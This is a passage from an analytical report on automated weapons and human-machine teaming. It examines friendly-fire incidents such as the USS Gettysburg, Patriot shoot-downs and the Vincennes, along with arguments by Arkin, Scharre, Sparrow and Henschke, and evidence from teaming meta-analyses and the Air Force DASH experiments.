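Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

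This time much of the equipment had failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports weeks of trouble with the system that identifies friendly aircraft. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that a radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification system had failed. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the returning jets as unknown.

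People also failed to stop the attack. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), emphasises weak cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues challenging a mistake). The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* likewise describes people at several levels who did not notice problems or did not speak up.

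| | USS Vincennes (1988) | USS Gettysburg (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Human error** | The crew linked a stray military signal to the airliner and reported a dive that never happened. | The crew trusted a faulty identification system and assumed that all friendly jets had landed. |
| **Equipment** | The radar data were accurate, but the identification device did not follow its target and the large screens lacked altitude. | The identification system and data link were unreliable, and radar coverage was reduced. |
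| **Training and organisation** | The air-defence coordinator was inexperienced, and the captain's adviser also had to handle radio reports. | The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group and had no part in planning that day's strikes. |

Automation might have helped on the Vincennes, which had the correct altitude on board. A program that compared spoken reports with the radar data could have exposed the false one. On the Gettysburg, a computer firing by itself would have had the same missing signals and "unknown" labels. The Navy later found the identification fault on other ships, which makes it a potential common-mode failure. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

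The investigators also judged the two captains differently. Those in the 1988 case asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and concluded that he had. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him, including what he and his crew had failed to use, and found it imprudent, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

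### The price of delay

Slow decisions let targets escape. A truck-mounted missile launcher may fire and drive away before a headquarters approves an attack on it, leaving the forces that waited to face its next salvo. Deptula argues that the side that completes its attacks faster will end the war sooner, with fewer military and civilian deaths on both sides. That does not follow if the enemy speeds up too, or if the extra attacks hit the wrong targets.

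Delay can also get a force's own people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the ship did not defend itself in time. The attack killed 37 sailors. The United States then revised its rules to stress that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty's inquiry listed the Stark attack among the reasons Rogers fired 14 months later, killing the people on the airliner.

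A simple calculation shows how the two dangers compare. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Suppose that a hostile aircraft would kill 37 sailors if the captain held his fire, that an innocent one carries 290 people, and that every life counts equally. Firing saves lives on average only if

p × 37 > (1 − p) × 290

The captain would therefore have to be about 89 percent sure that the aircraft was hostile. If the attack would kill 290 sailors, anything better than even odds would be enough. The required certainty depends on how much he stands to lose by waiting, although no captain calculates this in combat and the law sets its own tests.

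Some attacks leave almost no time to wait for a human decision. Crowe wrote that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could reach a ship within seconds of launch. A person who had to approve each shot against several such missiles could easily run out of time. Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, notes that some military planners think people in the loop already slow decisions dangerously.

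The case for automatic fire is strongest against incoming missiles, which carry no people and leave little time to respond. But it depends on correctly identifying the object as a missile, and the Gettysburg's crew mistakenly thought they were shooting at one.

### Could a machine obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. A machine feels neither fear nor anger, so it will not panic or take revenge. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is certain. It also lacks the human habit of fitting evidence to existing beliefs, and Arkin has cited the Vincennes as an example of the harm that habit does. He accepts that machines may be imperfect, provided they break the law less often than people do.

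The point about self-protection is persuasive for an uncrewed vehicle. In the calculation above, if nobody is aboard or depends on the vehicle for protection, waiting puts no lives at risk and there is no reason to fire on an uncertain target. But a machine defending the Vincennes would have had a crew of several hundred to protect, so Rogers would have had no more time to decide, even if the machine had no need to protect itself.

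Arkin's argument also applies better to crimes of revenge than to crimes committed under orders, because a machine would not avenge a dead friend but would not refuse a criminal order either. Deptula, who makes a similar case, contrasts autonomous weapons with the rage and hatred of people who kill civilians on purpose, citing Russia's war in Ukraine and the Hamas attack on Israel. But if leaders want civilians dead, weapons that feel no rage or hatred will not stop them, and they will have replaced soldiers who might have disobeyed.

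The main objection is that Arkin assumes the machine can recognise what it sees and judge what the law requires. A program can follow the rule against attacking civilians only if it can tell who is a civilian. It may also have to recognise that a fighter is surrendering, or weigh the expected harm to bystanders against the military value of a target. A machine can be calm and still lack these abilities. Deptula writes that it "seems possible" to build such judgment into software, but this is a prediction, not a test result. He also argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select their targets, but a weapon could select a civilian target, such as a school bus.

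Deptula's argument is stronger when he points to working systems such as the Phalanx gun, which has defended ships automatically for decades. That record applies to shooting down missiles at sea, a much narrower task than telling a farmer from a fighter in a village. Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, would keep AI out of any task where it currently makes more errors than are acceptable.

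The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Arkin's low opinion of people more than his hopes for machines. The Gettysburg investigation describes a crew that missed warnings, believed what it expected to be true and was slow to stop. It also describes faulty software that deprived the crew of signals it needed. The Navy responded by repairing the software and starting 15 training initiatives. The experiments described in the previous section gave discouraging results on machine recognition, but none tested compliance with the law.

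A fair test of Arkin's claim would give soldiers and machines the same sensor data, in the conditions where the weapon would operate, and count each group's wrongful attacks and missed threats. It would have to include broken equipment, deliberate deception, and cases like Flight 655, in which the data are accurate but do not identify the aircraft.

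## What person and machine each contribute, and whether the team does better

Soldiers and machines both make serious mistakes, and people pair them in the hope that each will catch some of the other's. To argue for such teams, Scharre breaks down what a human operator does today. If she has several jobs, a machine can take over one and leave her the rest.

### The operator's three roles

As an *essential operator*, a person does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, such as steering it. As a *moral agent*, she judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to people nearby. As a *fail-safe*, she watches for malfunctions and changed circumstances and can alter or halt the attack.

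Scharre finds all three roles in one American strike from the Kosovo air campaign. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E fighters went to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. They carried the AGM-130, which the weapon systems officer in the back seat steers remotely using images from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. One crew launched at coordinates from the air operations centre without having seen the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

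The officer was an essential operator because the weapon could not find its target without him. He and his pilot acted as moral agents when they decided that destroying the target did not justify hitting a church, and as fail-safes when they broke off an attack that no longer matched their plan.

The example is better evidence for checking the target again late in the attack than for human superiority over machines. The coordinates came from the operations centre, and the weapon worked properly. Software could also have done part of what the officer did. If it had steered the weapon into a field whenever it detected no radar by the last few seconds, it would have spared the church too, but it would also have wasted weapons whenever smoke hid a real radar. It would not have treated the church differently from a barn unless someone had programmed it in advance to give churches more weight.

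A person can fill some of the three roles without filling the others. A bomb that steers itself by satellite needs no essential operator after release, but Scharre would still count its crew as moral agents and fail-safes if they could watch the target area and had enough time to call the bomb off. Outside war, he points to life-support machines, which keep patients alive while people decide whether to continue, and to airline pilots, who increasingly serve as a backup to the automation that flies the aircraft.

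Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's work in many weapons, often with greater accuracy. He thinks the other two roles may be far harder to automate, because people can be held responsible for moral judgments and can respond to situations nobody planned for.

### Petrov and the value of context

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person responding to such a situation. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

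Petrov later explained that he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new warning system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

That answer is correct, but some of Petrov's reasoning would be easy to program. A computer could wait for ground radars to confirm a satellite warning. His argument about the number of missiles is harder to automate because it depended on an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, which a programmer would have had to think of beforehand. Petrov's job was only to advise the people who would decide whether to launch missiles, and nobody can know what they would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

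Context can mislead as well. On the Vincennes, the crew's knowledge of recent threats made a harmless airliner look dangerous. Petrov had similar reasons to fear an attack. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with the United States were very tense. His decision shows that a person can contribute knowledge a machine lacks, but a single case, famous because it ended well, cannot show how often people do so.

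### C-RAM, step by step

Scharre's model for dividing the work is C-RAM, the system that protects US bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its weapon is a fast-firing Gatling gun aimed by a radar and a computer.

When someone fires a mortar at the base, a network of radars automatically detects and tracks the round. Friendly aircraft are often nearby, so the software also creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each of them, where the gun may not fire. The operator then checks that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the engagement zone. If she is satisfied, she presses a button, and the system does the remaining tracking, aiming and firing. Scharre quotes an operator who says the crew has no direct control over the gun and serves as "a final fail-safe in the process".

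Scharre thinks C-RAM could in theory work safely and lawfully without anyone pressing the button. The United States developed it after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, and he understands why the designers wanted two safeguards. The software tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person is there to handle situations the software's designers did not foresee.

A second safeguard helps much more if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the software fails to protect a friendly aircraft in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those errors. Together they would fail once in 10,000 situations. But if the software failed because an identification signal never arrived, and the operator's screen relies on the same signal, she would miss nearly all of those errors too, and the combined rate would stay close to 1 in 1,000.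 The sailors on the Gettysburg had this problem when they tagged returning jets as unknown.

C-RAM is also an unusually easy case for the operator as moral agent. An incoming rocket carries nobody, so the operator only has to confirm that it is a rocket and that no aircraft is in the way. A person approving a strike on a truck in a town would have to consider who is inside, who is nearby and whether the truck is worth attacking, and the machine's speed and precision would not help them answer those questions any faster.

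Scharre adds that C-RAM's operator would be in the loop "in name only" without training that requires judgment and a culture that holds people responsible.

### The chess analogy

Scharre used chess as evidence that a human-machine team does better than either partner alone. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. A year later he introduced centaur chess, which is played by human-computer teams. The person manages the strategy, points the computer's search towards promising moves and chooses between programs when their recommended moves differ, while the computer checks for blunders and missed opportunities. In 2016, Scharre concluded that the world's best chess players were human-machine teams.

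In a footnote to the same report, Scharre limited this conclusion considerably. He said that in fast games, with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected that threshold to rise as programs improved, until people would add nothing however long they had to think. His source was a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, whose title suggested that a turning point in this kind of chess might be near.

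Chess programs have improved since then, and the leading ones now play far better than any human champion. A person who overrules one is therefore much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, games between top players now nearly always end in draws. People may still contribute by choosing openings and deciding how to use computing time, but this rarely affects the results. Scharre's claim may have been true for a time, but it is no longer a good argument for teaming.

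The decline of chess teams does not refute his argument about weapons, and their earlier success did not support it very well, because chess does not test how well people cope with surprises or deception. Every position falls within the rules, and the program always has complete information about the board.

The effect of time pressure is more likely to carry over from chess to weapons. Scharre compares fast chess with defence against a salvo of missiles, where the person may have too little time to contribute.

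### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Experiments on ordinary tasks give a broader test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that suits the results.

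The review expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.5 medium-sized. The human-machine combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a g of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

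The result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the review's figures as +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people. People who were better than the machine apparently knew when to use its advice, but those who were worse often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams lost performance on average when they made decisions and gained when they created content. Approving an attack is a decision, so this finding weakens the case for keeping a human in the loop. But the same summary reports no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems may have worked better with people.

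*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis from the same research group, has weakened that hope. It again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53 across 1,955 effects), but that the combinations did worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier review mostly covered AI from before text and image generators became common, so the loss does not seem to be peculiar to one kind of AI.

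*AutoAnalysis* includes only 171 effects from tests that also measured the AI working alone, about one for every eleven that compare the team with people alone. Most research can therefore show that people do better with a machine, but not whether the machine would do better without them. Anyone who defends human approval on grounds of accuracy needs to compare the team with the machine alone.

The results behind these averages also differ widely. In both of the newer comparisons, about 93 percent of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so a particular weapon and crew could do much better or much worse than the average.

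Scharre expects people to help in cases unlike those the machine was trained on, so such cases test his argument more directly. *Confirmation bias* describes one study in which Liu and colleagues (2021) gave teams such cases in three difficult tasks. The teams still did no better than the AI alone. This is only one study, but it suggests that a person does not automatically become useful when cases differ from the machine's training data.

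### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Military tests of teaming are rarer. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of them called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers spend a week or two building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Crews of battle managers then work through simulated combat problems. The tools propose actions but don't fire weapons, and people decide what to do with the proposals.

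In the first event, four companies and a military coding team built tools to work out which actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that battle managers from the United States and Canada first handled a scenario without the tools, then similar scenarios with them. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

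Because the crews always used the tools second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but it could explain part of a smaller change in accuracy. Having half the crews use the tools first would have separated the two effects.

The second event, in the summer of 2025, compared how people working alone and people using the tools chose the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and again matched human accuracy. Major General Robert Claude was less enthusiastic in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to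 produce three, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. For example, it had assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud.

These two accounts are compatible if people also proposed many plans that would have failed. But a machine that makes the same proportion of errors while working much faster leaves people far more errors to find. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, although the Department of War says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 300 solutions would include 90 bad ones. An operator who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check them all, about three times as long as crews took to write three plans themselves. In practice, the operator would look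 at only a few, and the quality of the result would depend on how the software ranked the solutions.

At the third event, in September 2025, six companies and one military team built tools for planning whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

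Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains why this comparison needs care. Colonel John Ohlund, by then the programme's director, said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing material of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reworked all the data in advance so that its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

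The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. A fairer one would include the average tool and the best crew. The Air Force judged the plans itself, in an experiment meant to advance its own programme. Henley's account does not give the number of operators or the rules for calling a plan viable, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scores depended on a few people or on the judges' preferences.

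The most important missing figure for the teaming argument is the score for people and software together. To use invented numbers, the team might have reached 99 percent if operators had corrected the best tool's remaining errors, or fallen to 85 percent if they had replaced good plans with their own. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the software's proposals were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That is encouraging, but it is one participant's impression.

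The Air Force has continued the series in 2026. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes MASH, an event that combined tools from the first three experiments and brought in operators from the Space Force. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions and better teaming in July, while the data were still being analysed. In September, Henley (2026) announced the results of another DASH event and again emphasised speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a Space Force member led a mixed crew at that event, and researchers collected data on the operators' workload. Lower workload could leave operators more attention for checking, but a test would have to count the errors they catch to show whether they use it that way.

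### When a person improves on the machine

A person improves on a machine only if she can tell when it is wrong. How reliably she must do this depends on how often the machine errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a weapon waits for approval, and let e be the share of its proposals that are wrong. The operator refuses a share d of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones. A wrong strike does harm W, and refusing a right one causes a loss L. Her veto does more good than harm only if

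e × d × W > (1 − e) × f × L

The table uses invented rates to show what happens to 10,000 proposals if she refuses half of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong strikes prevented | Right strikes refused | Right strikes refused for each wrong one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 180 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 198 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 200 | 400 |

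The operator is equally good at her job in each row, but a better machine gives her fewer errors to catch and more chances to interfere with correct proposals. This may explain much of the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. An experiment that scores average accuracy in effect treats W and L as equal, and by that measure the operator improves the first machine's results but worsens those of the other two.

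In war, striking the wrong target and refusing a proper strike rarely do equal harm. If a wrong strike would hit a school bus and a refused one would let a truck escape until tomorrow, it may be worth refusing hundreds of proper strikes to prevent one wrong one. When the targets are incoming rockets, however, refusing to fire may kill people on the base. An operator can therefore be worth having even if they lower a weapon's average accuracy, but the military would have to show that wrong strikes are bad enough to justify the targets it gives up.

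The formula also treats each proposal separately, so it doesn't count the operator's chance to stop a persistent fault after the first wrong strike. The meta-analyses compare average performance and are not designed to measure this benefit either.

If the operator refuses right and wrong proposals at the same rate, her veto helps only when the average strike does more harm than good, and in that case nobody should be using the weapon. To do better, she needs information that the machine lacks or has not used, as the F-15E crew had with a picture of the church and Petrov had with ground radars. Letting the operator see the picture should also raise d, because people and vision models often err on different images.

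Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) says the mistakes in the second DASH event were subtle, and that such errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. An operator who does not know how cloud affects an infrared sensor could approve a plan that ignores the effect. If the software does most of the planning, fewer people may learn enough about planning to spot its errors.

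People can also trust a machine too much or too little. Many experiments show them accepting its errors too readily, which is called automation bias. Some people reject its help altogether. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, will not fix this, since either instruction tends to move d and f in the same direction. Operators need to recognise the cases in which the machine fails.

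### Will the machine lead the team?

*Minotaurs Not Centaurs* challenges the assumption that people will lead these teams. Sparrow and Henschke point out that AI has become good at many tasks people find intellectually hard, such as combining data from many sensors, while robots still struggle with things people do without thinking, such as crossing mud or handling unfamiliar objects. An army that automates whatever is easiest will therefore give machines planning and target selection, and leave people to load guns and clear buildings.

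They find this arrangement in civilian work already. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides where to store goods and tells workers what to collect and where to find it. Workers could not find the products without the software, because the storage follows no order that a person could remember. Long-distance truck drivers increasingly follow routes an algorithm chooses, while sensors monitor their driving.

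Soldiers could come to obey a machine without being ordered to. Sparrow and Henschke discuss a US Army headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and the Army's interest in adding software that detects targets and predicts events. Officially, the software would only advise. But if it combines data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, it may have more information than the person wearing the headset. A soldier who overrules it could endanger the rest of the squad, and after enough experience of this, soldiers would treat its advice much like an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model of good teaming, may already be a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict the computer.

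The DASH results make this objection more plausible. If a planning tool were right 97 percent of the time and its users 48 percent, a commander would have good reason to discourage the users from changing its plans. The users would keep the formal power to decide but seldom have grounds to use it. The experiment's limitations make those figures a poor guide to real operations, but even a smaller gap would create pressure to accept the tool's plans.

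Sparrow and Henschke see moral arguments for and against this development. Faster target selection may prevent attacks on friendly forces and expose soldiers to less danger, and a state fighting for a just cause has a moral reason to want an effective army. But they also worry, drawing on Immanuel Kant, that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people and so would treat them merely as tools. They admit that this objection is hard to state precisely, because human commanders also send soldiers to die for larger purposes. Still, they find something wrong in giving a machine the authority to send people to their deaths, and they point out that anyone who agrees will find it difficult to defend letting a machine kill people.

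They also concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated. An AI might direct a squad while a human officer commands the AI, so the same force would look like a minotaur to the squad and a centaur to the officer. This narrows the disagreement, since Scharre never required a person to control every task, but some disagreement remains because the officer may depend on the same software to understand the battle.

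Scharre's 2016 report predates the objection but contains a partial reply. He recognised that an operator who trusts the machine without question is not a real safeguard, and he wanted militaries to train operators to take an active part. He sees deference as a failure of training and organisation that armed forces can correct, whereas Sparrow and Henschke think it will often be the sensible response to a machine that performs better. Training can teach an operator to question the machine's proposals, but it cannot give her the time or independent information she needs to judge them well. Scharre's reply is convincing when she has both, but when she has neither, the machine is in effect choosing the target, even if she must still approve it.

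## When a person must approve each attack

An operator who must approve each attack can catch a machine's mistakes only if she has grounds for refusing. Whether she does depends on what her screen shows, what she can check by other means, how long she has and the consequences of refusing.

### What the operator can check

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot battery's radar detects objects in the air and sends the data to a computer control station. The computer compares each object with stored criteria and displays its conclusion to the operator as a symbol. The symbol doesn't show whether the object barely met the criteria or how often friendly aircraft also meet them.

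Even if a computer rarely mislabels objects, about half of its "missile" labels can be wrong when enemy missiles are rare. Suppose that one in every 10,000 objects the radar tracks is an enemy missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The computer recognises 99 percent of the missiles and mistakes only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. Out of 100 million objects, it would correctly label 9,900 missiles and wrongly label about 10,000 aircraft as missiles. An operator who has heard that the computer mislabels only one aircraft in 10,000 could easily think that a "missile" label is almost certainly right, when about half of those labels are wrong.

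A second piece of evidence would help her. Suppose she sends a radio query that missiles never answer and that friendly aircraft fail to answer one time in 20. If no reply comes, the chance that the object is a missile rises from about 50 percent to about 95 percent. But if the computer already used the lack of a reply to label the object, she learns nothing by repeating the query, though she may feel more certain.

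Refusing an attack does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. But if a missile is heading for the operator's own radar, wrongly refusing to shoot it down may get her and her crew killed, and she has far less time to look for a second piece of evidence.

Requiring approval for each attack can also keep an error from being repeated, but only if the operator learns the result of one attack before she approves another. If a commander approves 500 targets in one sitting, he does so before any result comes in, and a fault in how the software chose the targets can affect the whole list.

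### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet over Kuwait and killed both men on board. The British inquiry's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), also gives the time as 2348 on 22 March, evidently in Greenwich time. Scharre's date of 24 March is wrong in either time zone.

The Tornado was descending to its base after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming towards them. The object did not respond to an electronic identification query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

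The label they relied on was weak evidence because the computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria once the jet began to descend. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, given the known threat from Iraq.

The missing reply gave the crew little new evidence, because the computer had already used silence as one sign of a hostile missile. Scharre counts the computer's identification, the electronic query and the human operator as three "separate, independent systems" that all failed. On the British account they were closely connected, because a reply on the encrypted channel would have stopped the computer from classifying the jet as a missile, and the crew had little to go on except that classification and the missing reply.

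The Tornado did not respond because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted channel before the flight, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery could not check for it because nobody had loaded the codes. If the Tornado's equipment had lost power, it might not have responded to that query either.

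The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, though people still made the decision to fire. The inquiry concluded that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with broken equipment.

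Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado even without better information. Its flight path was changing, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified it if the crew had held their fire. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on failed equipment aboard the jet and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's software criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation and missing codes.

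John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience of how people work with air-defence systems, according to CNAS (2017), Scharre's think tank. Scharre cites his finding that Patriot operators showed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" and in effect ceded responsibility for control to the machine. This is automation bias, but soldiers who trust a system because their instructors told them to are also doing their job as they learned it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes an individual's bias from an organisation's decision to have its staff trust a system more than it deserves. The Patriot crew's approval was at least partly due to such a decision, and telling individual operators to be more sceptical would not have changed the doctrine.

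### The Hornet

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April, one battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre, there was no missile. Electromagnetic interference probably caused the false track, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars in a non-standard way.

The operator brought the battery from standby to ready so that it could respond. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, in which a ready battery immediately attacks any active threat, so it fired. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

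The operator either did not know that the battery was in auto-fire mode or forgot under pressure what "ready" would do. A person therefore took the last step before the launch without meaning to order one. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". That phrase conflates two safeguards, the power to stop a weapon and the power to approve each shot.

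A separate approval step would have given the crew another chance to question the track, but it might not have saved White. The operator would have seen a ballistic missile on the display and had good reason to approve the shot. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the Hornet. Scharre, who corresponded with Hawley about the case, suggests that the interceptor's seeker may have locked on to the jet because it happened to be nearby.

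Confusing controls can also result from the way armed forces buy software. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents are more likely when operators can comment only in the final tests, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. Earlier trials with ordinary crews might have shown that people forget what "ready" does in auto-fire mode.

### Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements

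Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion, or 18 percent, killed friendly aircrew, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. In the other nine, the batteries appear to have shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The risk per flight would matter most to a pilot, but the share of engagements that went wrong is more relevant to a Patriot operator deciding whether to fire.

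That share is also very uncertain. Two errors in 11 engagements are consistent with a long-run error rate between about 2 and 52 percent. The 11 engagements exclude every proposal that a crew refused. If crews refused ten false alarms, the figures would not include them, so the 18 percent does not measure how much human approval helped.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance and, according to SpaceNews, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. These conclusions fit the Hornet case well, but the crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to refuse and lacked the information and training to use it.

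### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by details such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

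Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be riskier than none, and their statistical model supports this. People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice question wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who had got them all right.

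Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the recommendation types were correct. These percentages therefore measure people's willingness to follow advice, which is only part of automation bias. Many participants also had good reason to welcome help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

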